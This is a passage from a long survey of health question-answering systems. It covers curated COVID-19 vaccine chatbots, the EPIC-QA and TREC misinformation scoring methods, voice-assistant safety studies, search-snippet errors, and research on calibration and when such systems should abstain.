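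Much of the work also serves few people. In July 2021, 45 concerns covered about 80% of the messages that the classifier could match, and the other 136 covered the rest. Those 136 still need answers, because a rare question, such as whether someone with multiple sclerosis can have the vaccine, may matter more to the person asking than a common one.

Use of VIRA also fell steeply. After the researchers removed very long, very short and garbled messages, about 6,300 remained from July 2021 and 400 from April 2022. The experts still had to keep the whole list up to date for this smaller audience.

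VIRA had unusual support for this. Johns Hopkins' *Vaccine Information Resource Assistant (VIRA) Conversation Corpus* lists engineers' time from IBM, start-up money from Bloomberg Philanthropies and advertising credits from Meta. *Three U.S. Health Departments Awarded in the VIRA Chatbot Competition*, from NACCHO, the national association of local health departments, later announced customised versions for organisations in Charlotte, Los Angeles County and Boston. The areas they serve have a combined population of about 11 million, which is not a count of the bot's users. Sharing the general answers reduces the work for each organisation, but somebody in each place still has to maintain the local ones.

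Curation therefore suits subjects where many people ask the same questions, a badly worded answer could do harm, and an institution will pay for upkeep. Vaccination in 2021 met all three conditions. Curation works poorly for questions that depend on a person's medical history, and in the first weeks of an epidemic, when experts may not yet have an answer to approve. Volunteers put Jennifer online in a day, but keeping it accurate took many more people and much more time.

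### An approved answer to the wrong question

The experts' approval covers an answer together with the question they had in mind. It doesn't cover the program's decision that a user is asking that question. Three entries on VIRA's list show how close the alternatives can be:

- "Can I get the vaccine if I have allergies?"
- "Can I have the vaccine if I'm allergic to penicillin?"
- "Can I get the vaccine if I have had allergic reactions to vaccines before?"

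Suppose someone types "I had a bad allergic reaction last time, can I get it?" and the classifier chooses the general entry on allergies. A reassuring reply meant for people with hay fever could be dangerous for this person. Comparing the expert-approved reply with a medical source would find no error, because everything it says is true.

A user may also have little reason to doubt the reply. Nearly all the people Weeks and colleagues interviewed said they trusted VIRA because it came from Johns Hopkins. That trust is reasonable for the text of the answers, but the university's vaccine scientists didn't choose which answer to show.

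When a reply names its subject, the user can notice if the bot has answered the wrong question. In one published conversation, a user asks about side effects while breastfeeding, and the reply ends with the statement that the vaccines are safe "when you're breastfeeding". If the user had asked about something else, that phrase would have made the mismatch obvious, while a bare "Yes, it's safe" would have hidden it. Developers could also print the matched question above every answer, which would take almost no effort.

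Chatbots can also let users choose a question from a list. The vaccine chatbots in *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance*, a study in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore, accepted typed questions and let people browse a list. Johns Hopkins likewise published VIRA's questions and answers on a separate site. Someone who picks "allergic reactions to vaccines before" from a list knows which question the answer belongs to. However, browsing takes longer, and people can still pick the wrong entry if they don't know that the difference between two entries matters.

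## EPIC-QA: scoring answers for experts and for the public

A curated bot gives one approved answer per question, but many questions about a new disease have several partial answers in different documents. Someone who asks "What is the origin of COVID-19?" may want to know about bats, pangolins and the first human cases. Exact match and F1 compare a single span with a marked answer, so they can't measure the quality of a list of such findings.

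In 2020 the US National Library of Medicine and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised Epidemic Question Answering (EPIC-QA), a competition that scored such lists. Eleven teams took part between August and December. The fullest account is *Automatic question answering for multiple stakeholders, the epidemic question answering dataset* (Goodwin, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2022).

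The organisers expected experts and the public to need different answers, even to the same question. A program asked how a vaccine works should give a scientist the exact mechanism and a member of the public a general account. EPIC-QA therefore had two sets of questions, which overlapped considerably, and a two-part document collection. In the final round, the collection held 236,035 research papers from CORD-19 and about 118,000 public documents. Nearly all the public documents were news pages. The rest were 2,739 pages from US health agencies and the World Health Organization, and 263 threads from a heavily moderated science forum on Reddit.

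A program answered each question with a ranked list of up to 1,000 passages. Each passage had to consist of consecutive sentences quoted from one paragraph or section.

### How the indexers marked the answers

Seventeen medical indexers at the National Library of Medicine, with five to thirty years' experience, judged the passages. The indexers could not read 1,000 passages from every program, so the organisers pooled only the first five passages from each list for expert questions and the first eight for public ones. That left 45 to 60 paragraphs or sections per question.

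The indexers first read these, searched the collection themselves, and listed the separate facts, called nuggets, that answered the question. A nugget has to be small enough for an indexer to decide, yes or no, whether a sentence contains it. The indexers then went through the text again and marked the nuggets in each sentence. *Overview of the 2020 Epidemic Question Answering Track*, by Goodwin, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, gives the example of a sentence about Malayan pangolins that were smuggled into Guangdong and carried coronaviruses similar to the one that causes COVID-19. The sentence contains two nuggets, "Malayan pangolins" and "Guangdong province".

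Many nuggets are little more than keywords, and a sentence can contain the keywords without answering the question. One question was which COVID-19 vaccine trials were paused and what the safety concerns were. Goodwin and colleagues give an example in which the indexers found six nuggets, including "trial pause" and "patient safety", in a sentence about a pause in testing hydroxychloroquine, which is a malaria drug, not a vaccine. They don't report how often two indexers would have agreed.

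### The novelty score

EPIC-QA's score rewards new information in few sentences. If a passage has $n_s$ sentences and contains $n_a$ nuggets that no passage higher in the list contained, its novelty score is

$$\text{NS} = \frac{n_a\,(n_a+1)}{n_a+n_s}$$

Two new facts in one sentence score 2 × 3 / (2 + 1) = 2. In a passage of three sentences, the same two facts score 2 × 3 / (2 + 3) = 1.2. A passage that only repeats earlier facts scores zero. The sentence about hydroxychloroquine would score 6 if it were ranked first.

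The penalty for length also applies to caveats. A passage that gives one new fact in one sentence scores 1. Adding a second sentence to say that the result comes from mice lowers the score to 2/3, unless the indexers listed that fact as a nugget. Two more lenient versions do not lower the score when a passage spreads its facts over several sentences, but both still penalise a sentence that contains no nugget. The figures below are for the strict version, called "exact".

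A passage also counts for less further down the list. For a list of $l$ passages, where $p_r$ is the passage at rank $r$, the total is

$$\text{DNS} = \sum_{r=1}^{l} \frac{\text{NS}(p_r)}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

The organisers kept the first passage's full score, divided the second's by 1.58, and divided the third's by 2. Some questions have many more facts to find than others, so they then divided each total by the total for an ideal list, the best possible from the judged passages.

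Suppose a program's first passage states two new facts in one sentence, its second repeats them, and its third adds one more fact in one sentence. The program's total is 2 + 0 + 1/2 = 2.5. If the ideal list has a sentence with three facts followed by a sentence that adds a fourth, its total is 3 + 1/1.58 = 3.63. The program's final score is 2.5 / 3.63 = 0.69.

Trying every possible order of passages would take too long, so the organisers' software built the ideal list step by step, keeping the ten most promising partial lists at each step. This method could miss the best list, which would make every program's score on that question slightly too high. A bigger problem for anyone using the data today is that sentences no indexer marked count as containing no nuggets, so a new program can lose marks for a good passage that nobody read in 2020. CO-Search's results showed the same weakness when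 unjudged documents counted as irrelevant.

### Experts' questions and the public's questions

The table gives each team's best exact score in the final round, which had 30 questions of each kind.

| Team | Expert questions | Public questions |
|---|---|---|
| University of Texas at Dallas | 0.371 | 0.317 |
| Yastil_R (South Africa) | 0.362 | did not enter |
| University of Waterloo | 0.344 | 0.368 |
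| vigicovid (Spain) | 0.344 | did not enter |
| IBM | 0.329 | 0.264 |
| National Library of Medicine | 0.219 | 0.184 |
| UPC_USMBA (Spain and Morocco) | 0.127 | 0.172 |

A score of 0.37 means that the list was worth 37% as much as the ideal one, on average, not that 37% of the answers were right.

Texas came first on the expert questions and Waterloo on the public ones. Goodwin and colleagues take this as a sign that "one-size does not fit all", but the evidence is rather thin. Of the five teams that answered both sets, only the top two changed places, and teams could enter a different program for each set. With 30 questions, Texas's lead of 0.027 over Waterloo on the expert questions could also be due to chance.

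The evidence from the preliminary round is somewhat clearer. One team entered BERT models trained on frequently asked questions about COVID-19. Its best score was 0.389 on public questions but only 0.165 on expert ones. All five teams that answered both sets did better on the public questions, but only this team's public score was more than double its expert score.

Goodwin and colleagues also write that teams generally did better in the final round than in the preliminary one, but this is true only of the expert questions, where most teams improved. On the public questions, all four teams that entered both rounds did worse, and Texas's score fell from 0.475 to 0.317. The public collection had grown from 925 pages to about 118,000, which probably made the search much harder.

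Both winning teams started with BM25 and re-ranked the results with neural models. Each also tried a final step aimed at the novelty rule, but it changed the expert scores little, so ordinary relevance ranking evidently accounted for most of each score. Waterloo ranked sentences lower if they resembled those already chosen, which raised its expert score from 0.338 to 0.344. The Texas team used machine-generated questions to look for new nuggets, as Weinzierl and Harabagiu describe in *The University of Texas at Dallas HLTRI's Participation in EPIC-QA*. One version of this method raised the team's expert score from 0.364 to 0.371, and another lowered it to 0.360.

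### Relevance judgments from TREC-COVID

EPIC-QA took the questions for its preliminary round from TREC-COVID, the competition in which CO-Search and sabir were compared. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is NIST's long-running series of tests for search systems. Chen, Leaman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Action* that early in the pandemic, developers of search engines for coronavirus papers had no shared way to measure their results. TREC-COVID gave every team the same papers and questions, and its judges scored each document 2 if it was fully relevant, 1 if partially relevant and 0 if not relevant.

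EPIC-QA gave its teams these grades, so a reader model could start from documents that a person had marked as relevant. Goodwin and colleagues found that the grades helped with public questions but less clearly with expert ones. On expert questions, a team from the University of the Basque Country scored 0.338 with the marked documents and 0.341 with its own search. A paper can be relevant to a question without containing a sentence that answers it. Relevance grades also don't measure whether a paper's conclusions are right.

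### An answer that is stated and an answer that is true

The indexers didn't judge accuracy either. Under EPIC-QA's rules, a statement that answers the question counts "regardless of whether or not it is factually accurate".

The organisers chose this rule deliberately because they wanted to chart all the answers in the documents, including wrong ones that people might have found on their own, as an intermediate step towards other tools. The rule also makes practical sense. In 2020, papers on the same question often contradicted each other, and later work overturned some of their conclusions. Indexers could identify what a sentence stated but often couldn't tell whether it was true. Researchers reviewing a dispute also need to see both sides.

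The organisers addressed accuracy only through their choice of sources. To keep misinformation out, they filtered the news pages by website and took Reddit threads from a single forum. The research papers, which included preprints, had no comparable filter. Chen, Leaman and colleagues mention a paper linking 5G networks to the coronavirus. Its journal quickly retracted it, but some literature websites were slow to mark the retraction. If a program had quoted a paper like that in answer to a question about the origin of COVID-19, the rules would have allowed the paper's claim to count as a nugget.

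The novelty score can reward a program for returning contradictory answers. Suppose one passage states that children rarely pass on the virus and another states that they do so as often as adults, in one sentence each. A list with both passages scores 1 + 1/1.58 = 1.63 in either order, while a list with only the correct one scores 1. A program could hardly get a perfect score without including the false answers on the indexers' list. That is reasonable for a tool that surveys the literature, but a parent who reads only the first passage may get the false answer.

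Goodwin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the dataset can train "reliable question answering systems". The scores can't support that claim if "reliable" means that the answers are true, which is the sense that matters to the public. Labelling each nugget as true, false or unsettled would have helped, but it would have required the kind of medical judgement that physicians later supplied in rubrics for grading chatbots.

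### The TREC Health Misinformation Track

Another TREC competition, the Health Misinformation Track, does take truth into account. It addresses the concern, set out in NIST's *Proceedings*, that people who find false information in their search results may make bad decisions about their health. In 2020 its systems searched news pages from January to April of that year, taken from the same source as EPIC-QA's news.

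Each question asked whether a particular treatment could cause, prevent, worsen, cure or help with COVID-19. According to the guidelines from TREC (2020), assessors recorded whether each page was useful, whether it answered yes or no, and how credible it was. The organisers had already set the correct answer to each question, so they could tell which pages were wrong.

Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, explain how the scoring works. The organisers draw up two ideal lists for each question. The helpful list puts correct pages from credible sources at the top. The harmful list contains only pages with the wrong answer, and those from the most credible sources come first. The measure, called compatibility, is higher the more closely a system's ranking matches one of these lists. It builds on a formula known as rank-biased overlap:

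$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|R_d \cap I_d|}{d}$$

Here $R_d$ is the system's first $d$ pages, $I_d$ is the first $d$ pages of the ideal list, and $p$ is a number below 1 that gives the top places more weight. A good system has high compatibility with the helpful list and low compatibility with the harmful one.

The table shows five of the 2020 entries, with scores from NIST's *Results*. The usefulness score includes a rank discount like EPIC-QA's and does not depend on whether a page is correct.

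| System | Usefulness | Helpful compatibility | Harmful compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with the short title | 0.461 | 0.217 | 0.048 |
| BM25 with the full question | 0.605 | 0.366 | 0.125 |
| Waterloo, run m5 | 0.666 | 0.549 | 0.080 |
| Waterloo, run m8 | 0.602 | 0.490 | 0.016 |
| Santiago de Compostela, run CrdAdh | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.008 |

BM25 with the full question and Waterloo's run m8 score almost the same on usefulness, but BM25's harmful compatibility is nearly eight times as high. A score that doesn't measure truth, like EPIC-QA's, would not show this difference.

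Better searching can also bring up more misinformation. When BM25 searched with the full question instead of the short title, its results matched the helpful list better, but their harmful compatibility more than doubled. The run from Santiago de Compostela had the lowest harmful compatibility, mainly because it found little material, helpful or harmful.

The hard part is knowing which answer is correct. In 2021 the track moved to general health questions, such as whether to put ice on a burn, and BM25's ranking matched the list of harmful pages (0.144) more closely than the list of helpful ones (0.122). The best runs, again from Waterloo, scored about 0.298 for helpful pages and 0.040 for harmful ones, but people had first reworded each question to fit the correct answer. A fully automatic run from the same group scored 0.195 and 0.153, so it found more helpful pages than BM25 but also slightly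 more harmful ones.

The track can score accuracy because it asks about treatments for which its organisers could find a credible yes-or-no answer. Many of EPIC-QA's questions were too open-ended for that. The track also judges whole pages, so its results don't measure whether a bot would pick the right sentence from a good page.

### Nuggets written and judged by LLMs

Listing nuggets by hand takes experts a lot of time. In EPIC-QA's preliminary round, the indexers finished only 38 of the 87 questions before time and money ran out. Since 2024, TREC's organisers have given much of this work to LLMs.

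*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the current procedure. Several LLMs each propose nuggets from the relevant documents, and GPT-4.1 merges the lists. The software labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and GPT-4.1 then decides whether an answer supports it fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. In the organisers' example, about the place of sport in society, the answer fully supports one of three vital nuggets and partly supports the other two, so it scores 1/3.

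In some versions of the test, NIST's assessors may still edit the nuggets, and in the most manual version they also judge the answers. For the related task of grading documents, Upadhyay and colleagues found that LLMs ranked the search systems much as human assessors did, but agreed with the assessors less on individual questions. Automatic grading may therefore be good enough to choose between two systems but not to judge a particular answer.

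The 2025 biomedical track, in which experts found most answers acceptable but many citations unsupportive, used both kinds of grading. Across the 17 systems with full expert results, the published scores show a correlation of only about 0.27 between an automatic measure called completeness and the experts' results on how many of the required points an answer covered. This gives little support to Gupta and colleagues' report that the two agreed. The system with the highest completeness score, 88.7%, had the lowest coverage according to the experts, 22%. One likely reason for the mismatch is that completeness measures the share of an answer that is necessary, so a concise answer can score well while leaving out most of what the person needs to know.

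The experts in this track also checked for inappropriate or potentially harmful sentences, which EPIC-QA's indexers did not do. Such sentences were rare, at 0% to 4.2% depending on the system. But the system with the highest rate had all 30 of its answers rated acceptable, because an answer was acceptable if it at least partly addressed the question.

In a separate task, systems had to find papers that contradict a given statement. A bot that can find only supporting papers will make a claim look better established than it is. Experts checked 244 abstracts for ten questions. The best precision was 8.3% and the best recall 10%, both from the organisers' own simple baseline. The scores may be low partly because few papers contradict statements such as "meditation can lower cortisol".

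## Voice assistants and search boxes: wrong health answers given with confidence

*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) examined what people did after getting answers from the voice assistants Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. EPIC-QA's indexers graded passages but did not observe what people did after reading them.

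Fifty-four adults took part at Northeastern University in Boston between December 2017 and February 2018. All were native English speakers, because the assistants had misheard non-native speakers too often in a pilot. The researchers gave each participant two medication problems and one emergency to solve with each assistant. In one problem, a person who has asthma and a nut allergy and takes a blood thinner wants to know what to take for a headache. Participants read each problem, gave back the text and kept only a card with the medical terms. They then questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes and said what they would do.

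A hospital doctor and a pharmacist rated each potentially harmful decision from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death). They assumed the worst case, including that the person might repeat the action over time. The task totals in the table are derived from the published percentages.

| Assistant | Tasks | Participant decided what to do | Potentially harmful decisions | Potentially fatal decisions | Median trust, 1 to 7 |
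|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 | 6 |
| All | 394 | 168 | 49 | 27 | 4 |

Participants reached a decision in only 43% of tasks, and 29% of those decisions could have caused harm. Siri led to the largest number of potentially harmful decisions, partly because it gave people something to act on far more often. Google Assistant led to a higher share of potentially harmful decisions (35%, against 27% for Siri), although decisions made with Siri were more often potentially fatal. Alexa looks safe mainly because it gave people almost no information to act on.

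Siri ran on a tablet and often responded with a list of web pages that participants could open. Several said they trusted it more because they could see the websites and its transcript of their question. Those reasons are sensible, but Siri, the assistant people trusted most, also led to the most potentially harmful decisions.

The researchers deliberately wrote problems that were too hard for the assistants, so everyday questions would probably have led to less harm. Apple, Amazon and Google have since rebuilt these products, so the 2018 figures don't apply to the current versions. The ways the answers misled people are still relevant to any program that gives a single answer.

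### A hangover question answered from an abortion-care page

In one task, the participant had heard that taking Tylenol (paracetamol) before drinking could reduce a hangover. The participant asked Google Assistant what to take for a hangover, without mentioning Tylenol or the timing. The assistant read out a passage from the website of Planned Parenthood, a reproductive health organisation. The passage advised taking a painkiller such as ibuprofen about half an hour before misoprostol, a drug used in abortions, to help with cramps.

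The assistant named the website but not the subject of the page. A careful listener might still have noticed the mismatch, because the passage mentioned cramps, nausea and bleeding but not alcohol. The participant was listening for the name of a medicine, heard one, and decided to take something "like Motrin", a brand of ibuprofen, without ever finding out whether it was safe to combine Tylenol with alcohol. The clinicians rated the potential harm as severe, though the advice may have been good for the page's intended readers.

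Another participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, for back pain and asked how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that drinking was fine until ten, which the clinicians rated as potentially fatal.

Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 harmful cases. They blamed the assistant alone for 13, the participant alone for 20, and both for 11. In the most common pattern, the participant left out a fact, such as another medicine, and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. The researchers count this as the participant's error, which seems a little harsh, since the assistants didn't ask what else the person was taking, as a pharmacist would.

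### Warnings displayed as instructions

Google's search page also gives single answers, called featured snippets. Google describes a snippet in its help pages as a short piece of a website, shown in a box when Google expects people to want a brief answer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) summarises earlier research that found health snippets mostly come from reliable websites. A snippet from a reliable website can still be wrong, though.

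In October 2021, a Google user reported on Twitter that a search about what to do after a seizure produced dangerous advice. The snippet had reportedly taken a hospital page's list of things not to do and displayed it as instructions. PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation* mentions the report alongside a similar failure by Alexa. Such an error is plausible, but the Twitter post doesn't show how many people saw the snippet.

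Suppose a page has the heading "Do not" above a list with the items "hold the person down" and "put something in the person's mouth". Each item is worded as an instruction, so it fits the question "What should I do?" A program that copies the list accurately but omits the heading reverses the meaning of every item. Displaying the whole sentence around an answer, as CAiRE-COVID did, wouldn't fix this, because the "not" is in the heading. A developer would have to keep each list attached to its heading.

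Such searches are not rare. About one in ten people in the United States may have a seizure in their lifetime, according to the CDC's *First Aid for Seizures*.

The evidence is firmer that Google's extracted answers left out important advice. Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, ran ten searches about bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and people who had stopped breathing. They collected 98 featured snippets and answers from the "People also ask" box, and set aside 66, mostly for not addressing the question. That left 27 different answers, which they compared with Red Cross guidelines.

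Eighteen of the 27 answers contained advice that contradicted the guidelines or was unsuitable for an untrained person. One suggestion was to roll someone onto their side during a seizure. Only three answers included advice to call an ambulance, and all three gave the US number, although the search was set to the United Kingdom. The source web pages had faults too, but 22 of them gave an emergency number, which the extraction usually dropped.

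A snippet can also be accurate and harmless but useless to the person who searched. UW News' *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) describes how, in March 2020, the linguist Emily Bender looked up a 24-hour nurse line for a friend who was afraid of catching COVID-19 in an emergency room. A snippet gave the number of a reputable hospital system, but the line served only patients with certain health plans. Her friend waited on hold for a long time before reaching a nurse who couldn't help.

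### How a wrong answer gets a high score

Google doesn't publish exactly how it picks snippets, but the extractive readers in COVID-19 bots can easily give a wrong answer a high score. Their probabilities compare only the spans on offer. Suppose a passage has three possible starting points for an answer, with scores of 2, −1 and −1. The formula for start probabilities gives the first one

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-1}+e^{-1}} = 0.91$$

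Scores of 12, 9 and 9 would also give 0.91, because only the differences between them matter. The 0.91 means this starting point fits the question much better than the other two, but all three could be wrong. A "no answer" option adds another score to the comparison, but developers sometimes suppress it, as deepset did for the COVID-QA test.

How well an answer appears to fit a question also depends heavily on shared words and subject matter. Gizmodo's *Google Realizes It Needs to Do More to Fight Misinformation in Searches* describes an example from August 2022, when Google responded to the search "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" with the CDC's advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The advice looks relevant because it describes how to pull out a tick, but it is meant for someone using tweezers. A reader who sees only the snippet might take it as a yes.

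Domain shift makes matters worse, because a model learns what a high score means from one kind of text. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

so about 70 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. This can hold for encyclopedia articles and fail for medical papers.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) compared the confidence of a BERT model trained on SQuAD with its accuracy. A confidence of 0.6 was too low for SQuAD questions, which the model answered correctly about 80% of the time, and too high for questions from other datasets, which it answered correctly only 45% of the time.

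An overall figure can hide both problems. If equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions received a confidence of 0.6, the reader would get 62.5% of them right. The confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated, even though it is 20 points too low for one group and 15 points too high for the other.

### Learning when to abstain

Kamath and colleagues wanted the question-answering program to abstain when it was likely to be wrong and to answer as many other questions as possible. They measured coverage, the share of questions the program answered, at a fixed level of accuracy on those answers.

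Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which drew on news stories, trivia, web search results and harder Wikipedia questions. The developers of a real bot can't know in advance everything people will ask, so the researchers let the program practise on one of the other four datasets, not the one used in the test. They averaged the results over all 20 pairings.

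Their solution was a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether the reader's answer is correct. Its only inputs are the reader's five highest probabilities, the passage length and the answer length. Passage length helps because a longer passage has more wrong spans to choose from, and because length is a clue to the kind of text.

| Basis for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
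|---|---|---|
| Reader's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with extra reader training on a second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect separation of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The full calibrator raised coverage by about eight points at 80% accuracy. More than five of those points came without any training on unfamiliar text, so most of the gain came from using more information than the single highest probability. A variant that required more computation ran the reader 30 times on each question, with parts of the network switched off at random, and reached 60.0% coverage.

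To be more accurate, the program must refuse to answer many more questions. Based on these figures, it would get about 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. With the full calibrator set to 80% accuracy, it would answer 561, getting 449 right and 112 wrong, and would withhold about 150 correct answers. At 90% accuracy, it would give only 29 wrong answers but withhold about 335 correct ones, more than half of those it could have given.

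The true error rates are probably somewhat lower, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a gold answer. They inspected 100 confident "errors" in each of two pairings, and 62% in one and 34% in the other were acceptable answers or slightly different spans.

However, every passage in the test contained an answer, as in COVID-QA. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, the calibrator did little better than a program that refuses every question. Detecting that a text is unfamiliar is evidently a different task from detecting that it lacks an answer, and a public bot needs to do both.

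### Ten answers and a threshold

A small example makes the trade between errors and refusals easier to follow. Suppose a bot has prepared answers to ten questions about COVID-19, with these invented confidence scores:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

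The developer chooses a threshold, and the bot gives only the answers that reach it.

| Threshold | Answers given | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 4 |

A threshold of 0.50 removes two wrong answers without withholding any correct ones. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.80 withholds two correct answers but does not remove the wrong one, which scored 0.88. The developer can remove that answer only by raising the threshold to about 0.90, which withholds four of the six correct answers.

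The best threshold depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal is worth nothing, and a wrong answer costs $w$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it is worthwhile when

$$p - w(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

The threshold is 0.8 if an error is four times as bad as a correct answer is good, and 0.9 if it is nine times as bad.

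This rule works only if the confidence is well calibrated. With $w = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.6. In Kamath and colleagues' results, answers with that confidence would be worth 0.80 − 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.5 points each on SQuAD questions. On unfamiliar questions they would be worth 0.45 − 1.5 × 0.55 = −0.375, so refusing would be better even though the confidence is the same.

### Asking an LLM how sure it is

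An LLM can state its confidence in words or numbers. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested whether those numbers are accurate. They gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

The researchers sorted the answers into $M$ groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

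$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in group $m$, and the last part is the gap between the group's accuracy and its average confidence. A perfect score is zero, which means that average confidence matches accuracy in every group.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
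|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Accuracy and calibration weren't closely related. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but was overconfident, and its calibration was slightly worse than that of the much less accurate GPT-5-nano.

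Calibration also varied by subject. The average calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. That is discouraging for COVID-19 bots, since many questions about an epidemic concern prevention. But the researchers didn't control for difficulty, so the questions in that specialty may have been harder or more ambiguous.

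Boie and colleagues write that an error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, but this doesn't follow, because the measure ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. A model that gives a confidence of 80% and is right 90% of the time also has an error of 0.10, even though it is underconfident.

Earlier and smaller models did much worse. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. Every model tended to be overconfident. The calibration error was under 10% for GPT-4o but above 40% for the small model Phi-3-Mini.

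The probability that each model assigned to its answer while writing it was a better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence, though for GPT-4o the difference was tiny. Developers could use these probabilities to decide when a chatbot should decline to answer, but users don't normally see them.

Companies have since released newer models than any in these two studies, and those may be better calibrated, but there is little evidence either way for most medical uses. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, and that those studies often found overconfidence in wrong answers. Multiple-choice exams are also an easier setting than a worried person's incomplete question, where a model may give a confident answer to a question the person didn't mean to ask.

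### How people judge confident wording

People using a chatbot or search box usually see no confidence score, so they have to judge an answer by its wording and presentation. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, argue that a direct answer seems more final than a list of places to look. A direct answer also appears to confirm the question's assumptions. In 2021, for example, Google answered a search for the ugliest language in India with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak.

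Their argument is plausible, but a list of sources didn't protect the people who used Siri. The evidence on wording is more direct. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on an LLM's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty. This suggests that a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" can help. It helps only if it appears mostly with wrong answers. People learn to ignore the phrase if a chatbot adds it to every answer, and they come to distrust good advice if the chatbot adds it at random.

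In an April 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly eight in ten US adults said they were likely to look up health symptoms online. Nearly two-thirds of that group considered AI-generated results somewhat or very reliable, according to Futurism's *Dangerous Advice*. That trust is reasonable if most of the results are accurate, as Google maintains, but the survey doesn't show whether people can recognise the wrong ones.

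Google now often puts an AI Overview, a summary written by an LLM, at the top of its results. In the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the Stanford researcher Sonali Sharma said that these summaries often give "what feels like a complete answer". Readers had to click to see any disclaimer. Even a prominent general disclaimer would be of limited use, because it is the same for a correct answer and a dangerous one.

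### When refusing also does harm

Declining to answer can hurt people who have no other source of help. Birkun and Gautam point out that online instructions may be the only guide to first aid where ambulances are slow or a disaster has overwhelmed them. In the first weeks of COVID-19, many people likewise had questions that no doctor was free to answer.

The voice assistant study understates this harm. Its clinicians rated only the actions that participants said they would take, so a person who gave up counted as a failed task, not a potential harm. Participants reported no action in 73 of the 125 emergency tasks. In one of these emergencies, a friend at dinner has a puffy face and trouble breathing, which are signs of a severe allergic reaction. Doing nothing could kill the friend, just as following bad advice could, so Alexa's count of only two harmful decisions makes it look safer than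 it was.

The rule for setting a threshold can include this cost. If a refusal costs the user $r$ points, answering is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{w-r}{1+w}$$

With $w = 4$, the threshold is 0.8 for someone who can easily phone a doctor ($r = 0$) and 0.4 for someone with no other help, if we set the penalty for refusing at $r = 2$. An answer with a 50% chance of being right is then worth giving to the second person but not to the first, though a bot rarely has the information to distinguish them.

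This argument is a good reason not to build a bot that says nothing, but a much weaker reason to give doubtful answers. A program can tell people to call an ambulance even when it has low confidence in the rest of its answer, yet 24 of Google's 27 first-aid answers left that out. It can also ask for a missing fact, link to a full page of instructions, or offer similar questions to choose from, as Jennifer did at medium confidence. For first aid, Birkun and Gautam suggest that search companies stop generating answers automatically and work with trusted organisations instead. Basic first-aid instructions change slowly, so they suit a curated bot.

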